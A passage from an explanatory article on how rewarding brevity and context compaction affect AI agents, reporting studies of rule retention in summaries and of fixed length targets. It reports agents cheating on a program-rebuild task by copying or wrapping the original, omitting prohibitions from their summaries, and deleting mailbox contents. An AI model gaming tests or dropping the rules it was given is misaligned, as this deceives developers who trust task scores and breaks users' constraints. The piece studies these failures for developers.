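| What not to do or touch | 36.8% |

The agent can't continue unless the summary includes what to build, but it will continue without difficulty if the summary leaves out a prohibition.

#### Scores that stay the same

Salle and colleagues also tested agents on long tasks while varying how soon compaction began, from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. The scores barely changed for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, two models that can read about a million tokens at once. The agents kept their work in files, so they could reread those files to recover most of what a summary had dropped. On a test of reproducing research papers, an older model, GPT-5.3-Codex, scored 38% when compaction began at 160,000 tokens and about 60% when it began at 260,000 or later.

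On one set of tasks, the agents had to rebuild an existing program under three rules: no copying the original, no internet access, and no submitting anything derived from it or wrapped around it. Although the summary prompt included an explicit instruction to list constraints that should persist, the first summary left out an average of 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65.

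If each compaction had lost the remaining rules at the same rate as the first, about 2.9 rules would have been gone by the tenth. The actual loss was slower, which may mean that a rule that survives the first summary tends to survive later ones. But the average also combines very different models. GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.73 rules per summary and Claude Opus 4.6 dropped 0.51.

The lost rules don't explain the cheating, which began before the first compaction. Salle and colleagues suggest that an agent already breaking a rule may have little incentive to restate it, in which case the cheating would cause the omission. Their experiments cover only a few tasks, with two runs per task in each setting, but they show that a task score can stay level while most of the rules disappear, because the score doesn't depend on whether the summary contains them.

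### Which lessons transfer

The best-supported lesson is to let the measure that is easy to compute count only after the one that is harder to compute is satisfied. This worked for program size in the experiments by de Lima and colleagues, and rewarding brevity only in correct answers prevented the worst collapses on logic puzzles. Wang, Zhang and colleagues apply something similar to compaction. A separate component lists the user's instructions and adds the list to the summary, so the instructions no longer compete with the task for space. With this component, over 90% of the instructions survived. Asking for the instructions in the prompt helped much less, and retention on chats was still below 40%. In the terms of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, the list holds one group of attributes constant while the summariser shortens everything else.

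Setting the floor separately for each case also makes sense outside summarisation. A session may contain one instruction or ten, so a fixed minimum of three would be too high for some sessions and too low for others. Translation is a partial exception. PRO produced output of exactly the right length when it scored many sentences together, but output that was too short when it scored each sentence alone. A good translation of a sentence may be longer or shorter than its reference, so the reference length is a reliable target only over many sentences. A floor for each case helps only if the developer knows the right level for that case.

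The compaction studies also support checking outputs in other ways besides scoring them. Reading the summaries revealed the missing rules, and watching what the agent did with the mailbox revealed the deletions. Both checks take little effort compared with training. A developer who tracked only task scores would have seen that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 coped well with the tasks after compaction, but would have missed the problems with the rules.

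### Where the lessons fail

Ranking another measure above brevity gives no protection if the system can game that measure. In the tasks that Salle and colleagues used, the agent could run the original program but not read its code. A submission that called the original would pass every test and be very short, so it would win under any rule that combines test results with brevity. The tasks therefore forbid this, but most runs by a further model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, still contained some kind of cheating. Capping a learned measure helps because training stops pushing the score up before the score stops reflecting quality, but a cap doesn't help when cheating is the easiest way to reach it.

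Sometimes nobody can name an adequate level. A program should pass all its tests and a translation should be about as long as its reference, but an agent's notes should contain whatever later steps will need, which nobody knows when the agent writes them. Keeping the full record in a file doesn't necessarily help, because an agent may not use information that it can look up. When Salle and colleagues tried it, the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on reproducing papers stayed about the same, while GPT-5.3-Codex's score fell from 38% to about 24%.

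Zhang and colleagues avoid having to choose a level of brevity. Their system stores notes as separate items, adds new ones, updates existing ones and removes duplicates, but never rewrites the whole set. It aims for conciseness rather than brevity, so the notes can grow as long as the additions contain something new. Across agent tasks, it did 10.6% better on average than the methods they compared it with, although other parts of the system contributed to that gain. However, the model has to read a longer text at every step.

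The hardest case is a goal that a program cannot check at all. A program can confirm that a letter of condolence has the right name in it, but not that it comforts anyone. The developer can use human ratings instead, but raters tend to prefer longer summaries, and a reward model trained on ratings is reliable only up to a point. It may be better to ask for a rough length in the prompt than to reward brevity.

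If the developer does train for brevity, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second remedy still offers some guidance, because it requires a judgement about what is lacking now rather than a score for everything that matters. An editor who reads 20 of the letters may notice that they have become cold, even if she couldn't put a number on warmth. The training runs between readings have to be short enough that she notices before the letters have lost much.
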